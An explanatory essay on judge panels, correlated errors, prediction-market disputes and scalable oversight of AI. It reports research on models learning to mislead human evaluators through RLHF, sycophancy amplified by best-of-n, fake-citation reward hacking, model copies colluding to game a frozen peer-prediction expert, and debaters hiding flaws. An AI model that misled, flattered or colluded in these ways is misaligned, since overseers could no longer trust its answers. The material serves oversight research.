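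A vote among models cannot be right if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often this happens, as the copying example also illustrates. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could also look like unanimous failures.

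### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. That is less than half the figure for the models, but the comparison favours people. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, and the majority of those labels defined the correct answer. The method therefore counts a mistake as correct if most people make it, and so cannot detect these shared errors, which matter most here. Where the text has more than one reasonable reading, a model that disagrees with the human majority may not be wrong.

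*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a wider gap in forecasting. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half of all questions resolve to yes, two forecasters who independently pick random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 will have errors that correlate at 0.99. The shared outcome therefore inflates the 0.77, and comparing it with the human range is fair only if the earlier work measured errors the same way.

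These studies make it likely that people are more independent than current AI models, without showing by how much.

### Choosing more varied judges

Using models from different companies makes their errors only modestly more independent. In Kohli's panel, the two models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different families.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often two models accept the same false claim. It uses probes, simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

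The reason follows from the formula for joint errors. Two of the memo's reviewers, each with e0 = 0.2 and with c = 0.3 between them, will both approve an unsound memo 8.8% of the time. If the organiser replaces one of them with a reviewer who is more independent (c = 0.1) but less accurate (e0 = 0.35), the new pair will both approve it 8.9% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only the three leading models did better still. On a second dataset, about safety, the panel of all eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three.

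An organiser can also choose judges by how differently they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took pairs of models and compressed their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Responses that compress well together have more structure in common. Under majority voting, panels of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require many candidate models and many responses from each.

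### Giving judges different evidence

Judges who read the same fluent memo can all be misled by its fluency in the same way. An organiser could instead have one reviewer check the figures against their sources, another read a plain summary of the argument, and a third make their own estimate before seeing the conclusions. The proof behind self-resolving markets similarly requires each forecaster to bring evidence whose errors are independent of everyone else's.

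Changing the instructions is cheaper but a poor substitute. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answers and made the models' output more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Running several copies of one model, as Bosse and colleagues did to resolve their forecasting questions, does not remove errors built into that model.

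None of these experiments gave the judges different evidence, so they don't test the stronger remedy. Its main drawback is that each reviewer sees less. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't find a mistake that the summary omits, and if the same AI model writes all the summaries, its omissions become a new source of shared error.

### Hidden items with known answers

An organiser can mix in memos whose soundness is already known, without saying which they are, and pay judges for correct verdicts on them. This rewards judges for reading the memos rather than guessing what their colleagues will say. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even if the organiser checks only some reports, as long as there is some chance of a check.

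The bonus needed to make careful reading worthwhile depends on what else the organiser pays for. In the tone example, careful readers would be right about 74% of memos and people who judge by tone about 50%. A reviewer whose colleagues all judge by tone would lose $4.50 per memo in payments for agreement by reading carefully, and would spend effort worth $1. If one memo in ten is a check, the bonus for a correct verdict on it has to be about $230 to cover both. Without the payments for agreement, $42 would be enough.

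Check items work only while reviewers cannot recognise them. They also tend to be cases somebody could settle, and reviewers who do well on those may still make the same mistakes as each other on harder ones. An organiser can plant fluent memos that contain hidden mistakes, but only the kinds of mistake the organiser has thought of.

### Scoring rules and contradictions

A peer prediction scheme can remove the reward for using a signal that takes little effort to read, provided the organiser knows about the signal. In the tone example, the organiser would measure chance agreement only on pairs of unshared memos with the same tone. People who judge by tone then agree 95% of the time on those pairs too, so their score falls from 0.45 to 0. Careful readers keep their 0.12 if tone is unrelated to quality. If tone is a partial guide, with 80% of confident memos sound and 40% of the others, their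 score is 0.10. Reviewers can still coordinate on any signal the organiser has left out, such as the number of headings.

Another way to detect shared errors is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. For a memo, the two claims could be that its total cost is correct and that it is incorrect. After an adjustment for models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts. Like other consistency checks, it misses judges who are consistently wrong. For example, two models that overlook the buried mistake would accept the total and reject the claim that it is wrong.

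Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a memo 8 out of 10, the scores alone don't show whether the memo deserves an 8 or whether it deserves a 5 and every judge overrated it by 3.

Outside evidence also contains errors. Suppose the judges' shared error has a variance of 1, and the organiser checks them against an expert whose independent errors have a variance of 2. The judges will appear to share an error with a variance of 3, because every comparison includes the expert's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this distortion with two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges'. The organiser calculates the judges' apparent errors against each measure, then takes the covariance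 between the two sets, which is 1 in this example. For the memo, the measures might be an expert audit and the policy's final cost. Two similar AI models would be a poor choice because their errors would probably be correlated.

### Measurements for a given panel

An organiser could largely determine whether a particular panel's judges err independently by testing them on items with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such items to choose between voting methods, and Kohli found that the effective number of independent judges stabilised after about 200. The items should be about as difficult as the real ones and include some that all the judges are likely to get wrong.

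The error correlation alone is not enough to show whether judges err independently. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot in part of a panel by reversing the correct answers where biased judges already favoured the wrong one. As they reversed more answers, up to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. By then, when at least three quarters of the judges supported a verdict, it was wrong 21% of the time.

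The organiser therefore also needs to know how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, which takes more data. Five errors in 100 unanimous verdicts would be consistent with a true error rate from about 2% to 11%. To test whether reviewers are responding to a superficial cue such as tone, the organiser can show the panel confident and hesitant versions of the same memo. If approval rises across the panel with the confident version, the reviewers agree partly because they respond to tone in the same way.

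If unanimous verdicts are almost always right and the panel beats its best member on new items, the extra judges are worth paying for. If the best member does as well alone, the money is better spent on outside evidence. The organiser has to repeat the measurements whenever the judges or the kind of memo changes.

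## Whether the party being scored can sway the judge

The third question dividing the six positions is whether the party being scored can influence the judge. The judge's random mistakes matter less as the organiser collects more rulings, unless the party can influence the judge, in which case the mistakes grow as the party gets better at causing them.

### Choosing among drafts

Suppose a model writes several drafts of the memo and submits the one its judge rates highest, which developers call best-of-n selection. Suppose also that half of all drafts are sound.

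One judge makes random mistakes, approving 70% of sound drafts and 20% of unsound ones. The model submits any approved draft, or any draft if none is approved. A second judge always rates sound drafts at 7 and unsound ones at 3, except for the 5% of all drafts that are unsound but very polished, which this judge rates at 9.

| Drafts written | Submitted memo is sound: random mistakes | Submitted memo is sound: weakness for polish | Average rating from the judge with a weakness for polish |
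|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 7.2 |
| 16 | 78% | 44% | 8.1 |
| 64 | 78% | 4% | 8.9 |

With four drafts, the judge who likes polish gives slightly better results. With 64 drafts, the ratings are higher than ever, but nearly every submitted memo is unsound. Using ten judges would bring the 78% close to 100% if their mistakes were random and independent, but it would change nothing if they all had the same weakness for polish.

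Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this effect. Let g be 1 if a draft has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let U be the share of drafts that the judge rates no higher than this one. Choosing the best of n drafts raises the frequency of the trait by

n Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance across the model's ordinary drafts. If polished drafts fill the top 5% of the ratings, this comes to 0.95 − 0.95ⁿ, an increase of 14 percentage points with four drafts and 91 with 64. A similar formula covers training against a reward model. In both cases a trait spreads if it is more common among the highest-rated answers than among the rest, even if nobody wanted it and the model has no information about the judge's weakness.

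### Voters with bets on the question

UMA's token holders vote on Polymarket's disputed questions and may also bet on them. In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an analysis for Barron's, Devor (2026) examined a random sample of 50 questions that UMA had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had bets on the question, and in every case they voted for the side that would pay them.

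*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and UMA token holders had to decide whether that counted. According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the Wall Street Journal found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 in a year.

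Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two newspapers' figures, 72% and about 20%. The 72% comes from 36 cases in a sample of 50, which suggests a true share between 58% and 83%. The figures cover different periods, and the papers may have linked voters to trading accounts in different ways.

People who think the answer is yes will buy yes and vote yes, so a match between bets and votes doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote. Better evidence would come from voters who stated an opinion before they bet, or who changed their vote after selling.

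Polymarket told Barron's that the penalty for losing votes gives token holders a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the size of the bet. Suppose a losing vote costs $500. Someone with $100,000 at stake on a yes result then gains on average by voting yes against the evidence, if the vote has more than a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result.

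Large token holders have a much better chance of swaying the vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, which was enough to decide a question.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied to Barron's that the votes of people with bets had not changed any result. But a voter can move a market before the votes are counted. Traders had bet about $12 million on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29 the price of yes rose as high as $0.965, apparently because someone with about 10% of the vote had announced a yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then published a clarification saying there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the question settled at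 no. Anyone who knew in advance about the Discord announcement or the clarification could have made money.

Some bettors may directly lobby the token holders who act as judges. DL News saw chat logs in which one token holder said that prominent bettors often asked for votes matching their bets. Two bettors denied messaging token holders, and Lambur said UMA's team was not aware of anyone doing so.

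One voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because traders with money at stake have already spent the time it takes to read the contract and weigh conflicting reports.

In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead propose paying voters to check the evidence and making them risk enough to keep them honest. For a vote to be secure, they argue, the stake needed to control it must be at least as large as the possible gain from a wrong result. UMA's penalties are not tied to that gain. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the losing side may cost almost nothing, so an attacker could buy a million of them at $0.02 each, swing the vote and collect $1 million. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million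 in trading settled as if Ukraine had agreed to a US mineral deal, although no qualifying agreement existed.

Liu, Yang and colleagues propose a protocol in which a vote goes ahead only if voters have committed enough stake. Anyone who posts a bond can then appeal to a trusted reviewer, who confiscates the stake behind a wrong vote. In the baseline case of a simulation based on past disputes, they estimate that 99% of the questions that attracted enough stake would need rewards of no more than about $120.

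This would probably have stopped the mineral-deal ruling. It helps less with a question such as whether an interim agreement counts as permanent peace, because the reviewer has to identify votes that were objectively wrong. If reasonable people disagree about the wording, confiscating stakes punishes voters for reading the contract differently from the reviewer. Traders can also try to influence the reviewer, who is a named judge.

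### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Human evaluators of AI answers usually have no bet on the outcome, but they can still be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The questions were about long stories or required short computer programs.

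Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. It raised the false-positive rate e0, meaning how often people accepted a wrong answer, by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

The experiment became a standard example of a model learning to mislead people by accident. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the code and found that much of the result may come from the set-up. During training, the reward model was never given the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. The program also cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model being trained lacked the information to answer, so it could not learn to be right but could still learn to be persuasive.

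The researchers repeated the story experiment with complete stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so the 24.1% and 18.3% figures still lack a proper replication.

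The original work's first author defended the missing story as realistic, because human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole text either. This is a fair point about the judge, since people who oversee a system stronger than themselves will often lack the information to check it. But the worrying case is when the model has information that the judge lacks, and here neither had it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions.

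One experiment suggests that a model will often learn to be right if that is the easiest way to earn reward. Being right is less likely to be the easiest way when answers take a lot of work to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer with invented references. It looks just like a properly sourced answer until somebody checks the references, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that step.

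### Agreeing with the user

The same training can improve some answers and worsen others. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average reward.

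They then used best-of-n selection with ordinary answers. As n rose, sycophancy became more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore see an improvement while the model got steadily worse on a third of the questions.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. Its proponents prove that this prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise agreement, which is often only implied. A model trained against the detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses, so the developer has to protect the detector from manipulation as well as the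 original judge.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer. That person has a stake in the answer, like a token holder with a bet, and may share the mistake in it. If they are right, having someone else rate the answer would be a simple improvement, but they have not yet tested this either.

### Scoring answers with a weak expert

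Peer prediction looks attractive here because it replaces the judge's opinion of an answer with something harder to flatter, the answer's usefulness for predicting other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, may be far weaker than they are. Each round works like this:

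1. One participant's answer becomes the source, and another's becomes the target.
2. The expert assigns a probability to the target's answer without seeing the source.
3. The expert reads the source's answer and assigns a new probability.
4. The source's author earns the gain in log-probability.

As a formula, the score is

log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target).

The roles rotate through all the participants and experts, and each participant's final score is the average of their scores as a source. Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role they have, so they have no reason to answer differently. The organiser can also score the experts' probabilities with the log score.

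Two reviewers from the earlier pool of memos illustrate the size of the reward. Each approves half of all memos, and an honest verdict from one makes the same verdict from the other 62% likely. An honest source earns log(0.62/0.5) when the verdicts match and log(0.38/0.5) when they differ, averaging 0.03. A source that reverses its verdict averages −0.09. An answer that the expert recognises as empty leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0.

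The first of the paper's two theorems is that honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Honesty here means only that each model reports its private answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows their priors to differ if they all come from the same distribution and there are enough participants and experts. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The theorem guarantees this, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

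(16K/ε) log(K/ε + N/δ),

where N is the number of possible answers and K measures how informative answers can be about one another and how much the priors differ. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a yes-or-no question needs about 630 of each. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the formula gives about 800,000. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't promise it. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert.

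In that experiment, the participants were copies of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. Using a model judge's ratings to choose between the answers worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

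Qiu and colleagues also tested whether they could use scores to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a model judge, the judge's ratings did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. The researchers compare the expert to a juror who has to predict a defendant's answer with help from an informant. A weak juror relies heavily on the informant, while a capable one can manage alone, so a misleading tip distorts the weak juror's prediction more and lowers the informant's score more.

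The same mechanism is a problem when the expert is not weak. In another test, researchers measured how closely scores tracked correct answers when the participants were models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
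| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, peer prediction gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones. An organiser therefore has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on tasks with known answers, which assumes that the expert that works best on those tasks will also work best on contested ones.

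Peer prediction scores may not track accuracy well when the task is judging a policy memo. Across groups of questions, the scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging a policy memo is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

### From an equilibrium to a training run

Neither theorem shows that training will lead to the honest equilibrium. A model may settle into an uninformative one because it is easier to learn.

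The usual definition of an equilibrium, Nash's, also fits this kind of training badly because it considers a change in one participant's strategy while the others stay fixed. When the participants are copies of one model, an update to the model changes all of them together. A copy that would lose its reward by changing strategy alone may earn a high reward if every copy makes the same change.

If nobody retrains the expert, participants could raise their scores by all adding the same odd sentence to their answers. Suppose the expert gives the sentence in the target's answer a probability of 0.001 at first and 0.5 after seeing it in the source's. The gain is log 500, or 6.2, about 200 times what an honest memo reviewer gets. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the expert's probabilities reflect the participants' strategies, so the sentence would be likely from the start. That assumption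 fails when the expert isn't retrained.

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion. Their training experiment gave the model little opportunity to collude, because they collected and scored the answers first and then trained on the fixed pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the scores contain useful information about truth, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a model kept producing new answers and learning from their scores.

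They tested what happens when deception is widespread. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant usually did better by switching to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive.

Most models outside these experiments have never been trained on peer prediction scores, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, and the evidence is experimental. In the experiments, deception came mostly from prompts that told the model to deceive, and a model following such instructions does not respond to incentives. The researchers also tested a more realistic case, a model from the 2024 experiment on misleading human evaluators, and a weak expert again told it apart from an honest one. But that model came from the training set-up that Chandna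 and colleagues criticise, so it may be a poor guide to how deception would arise in practice.

A false belief that participants share is harder to deal with than a lie. As in earlier peer prediction schemes, participants who all believe the memo's faulty total can earn good scores, and one who has found the mistake may earn less. Qiu and colleagues expect better-informed answers to do well because somebody who understands a hard problem can often tell where others will go wrong. An answer that says "the total on page four is wrong, though most readers will miss it" could help a capable expert predict the other answers. But a 135-million-parameter expert may not benefit from the explanation, and participants have an incentive to describe other people's mistake whether or not they correct it.

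### Training on a model's own agreement

Developers can also do without other participants and reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a group with the same first author as the 2024 experiment looked for a set of labels that a model finds mutually predictable. For the memos, the method would try different ways of labelling a large pile as sound or unsound. For each memo, it would hide the label, show the model all the others and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. The best labelling is the one with the highest value of

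a × (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where a is a weight chosen by the developer.

Labelling every memo "sound" would make each label easy to predict. The second term is meant to prevent such solutions. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct. The researchers then trained models on the labels they found. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. It worked better than training on labels from paid human raters when the task was judging helpfulness.

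The method uses no reviewer, so the party being scored has no reviewer to influence. But it can only find a distinction that the model already makes. When the researchers tried to make it favor poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference, it did no better than chance. The same limit makes it risky to use a contested word such as "sound". "Sound" and "likely to win approval" may both divide a pile of memos neatly, and if the second is the more familiar pattern, the model's labels will follow it without any contradiction that would reveal the substitution.

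Majority-vote rewards are simpler. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues showed that a mathematics model could improve a great deal on competition problems this way without seeing any solutions.

Training a model towards its own most common answer works when that answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two different wrong ones 30% each. Training will push the 40% towards 100%. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%, training will push the wrong answer towards 100%. The model becomes more consistent in both cases, so an overseer can no longer use its consistency to tell whether its answer is right.

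Shafayat and colleagues reported a worse outcome in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, majority-vote training kept pace with training on known answers. When training continued, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every question. Its attempts then all agreed, so they all earned the full reward. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some questions with known answers.

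Majority voting needs short answers that can match exactly. Qiu and colleagues point out that it can't be used to compare long arguments, and that it produces a tie when two participants disagree. Peer prediction avoids both limits, and a participant who always gives the same answer earns nothing once the expert expects it.

Models that judge their own work can be biased more directly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, six models each ranked anonymous answers that included their own, and the ranks they gave their own answers matched human preferences poorly. Combining all six models' rankings reduced the problem, because each model favours a different author.

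### Debate

A persuasive AI model can sway the judge, so debate adds a second model to argue against it. The two models are equally capable and argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

For the fluent memo with a buried mistake, one debater would defend the memo and the other would point to the faulty total, so the reviewer would only have to check a sum. Nine in ten reviewers would have missed the mistake on their own, but most of those could now catch it. Debate also has an advantage over a fixed judge, because the critic becomes more capable as the defender does.

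The best-known debate experiment, like the work on misleading evaluators, uses questions about long stories that the judge cannot read. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Verdicts were also more accurate when the debaters were better at persuading the judge, the opposite of what happened with the judge who likes polish. However, the debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine, so an honest debater had reliable evidence to cite.

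Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. That second comparison gave mixed results in mathematics, logic and other tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

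A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake instead of defending it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. One side presents an argument with a hundred steps, and the other knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which an AI system can express doubt about a whole argument without finding the faulty step. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each of them is. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there. The researchers prove that an honest prover can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the main claim does not depend on tiny changes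 in the probabilities of the smaller ones. It is unclear how many real arguments meet that condition, and a memo whose recommendation rests on one close estimate of costs might not.

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues came closer to contested questions in 2025 by using disputed claims about COVID-19, although they still had an answer key. Their judges included people who were sceptical of mainstream views on the pandemic. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, and the gain was smaller among the sceptics.

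If the reviewers disagree about how much legal risk is acceptable, neither debater has a mistake to expose, and each can only make one consideration more vivid. The judge may end up better informed, or may just have heard the better speaker last. An organiser can check by rerunning the debate with the debaters' sides swapped. The arguments probably decided the verdict if the same side wins again, but if the same debater wins from both sides, the verdict measures persuasiveness, and training on it would make debaters more persuasive.

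### Tests under pressure

A fair comparison would test all the schemes under increasing optimization pressure, on questions where the researchers have the answers and the judges do not. The model being trained must also have enough information to answer correctly, which it lacked in the disputed story experiment. The researchers would record the reward and the true accuracy under each scheme throughout training. In the best-of-n example, a test that stopped at four drafts would have picked the judge that overrated polish.

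The schemes fail in different ways, so the same run should include some traps:

- Teach all but one of the participants the same false claim. Peer prediction passes if the remaining participant still earns more for telling the truth, and debate passes if that participant can convince the judge.
- Train copies of one model together on answers they keep generating, with a frozen expert in some runs and a regularly retrained one in others. If the copies start repeating odd phrases only with the frozen expert, retraining is a sufficient defence against that form of collusion.
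- Reward some debaters for long arguments with one hidden flaw, and measure how often the judge still reaches the right verdict as the arguments get longer.
- Include questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Majority-vote training should make those answers worse, and the researchers can see whether the gains elsewhere make up for it.

For contested questions, researchers could use memos whose main flaw emerges only later, such as when a budget overruns. They would store every scheme's verdicts and compare them once this proxy outcome is known. For the remaining disagreements, they could test whether a scheme's verdict stays the same when they swap the debaters' sides, rewrite the memo in a plainer style, or have a more persuasive model argue for it.

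Prediction markets could run a similar test much sooner. Polymarket could send a random half of its disputes to voters who have no bets and are paid to check the evidence, and leave the other half to the present system. Independent reviewers would then assess all the rulings without knowing which group made them. If voters with bets do as well as the paid ones, that would support Scout's argument.
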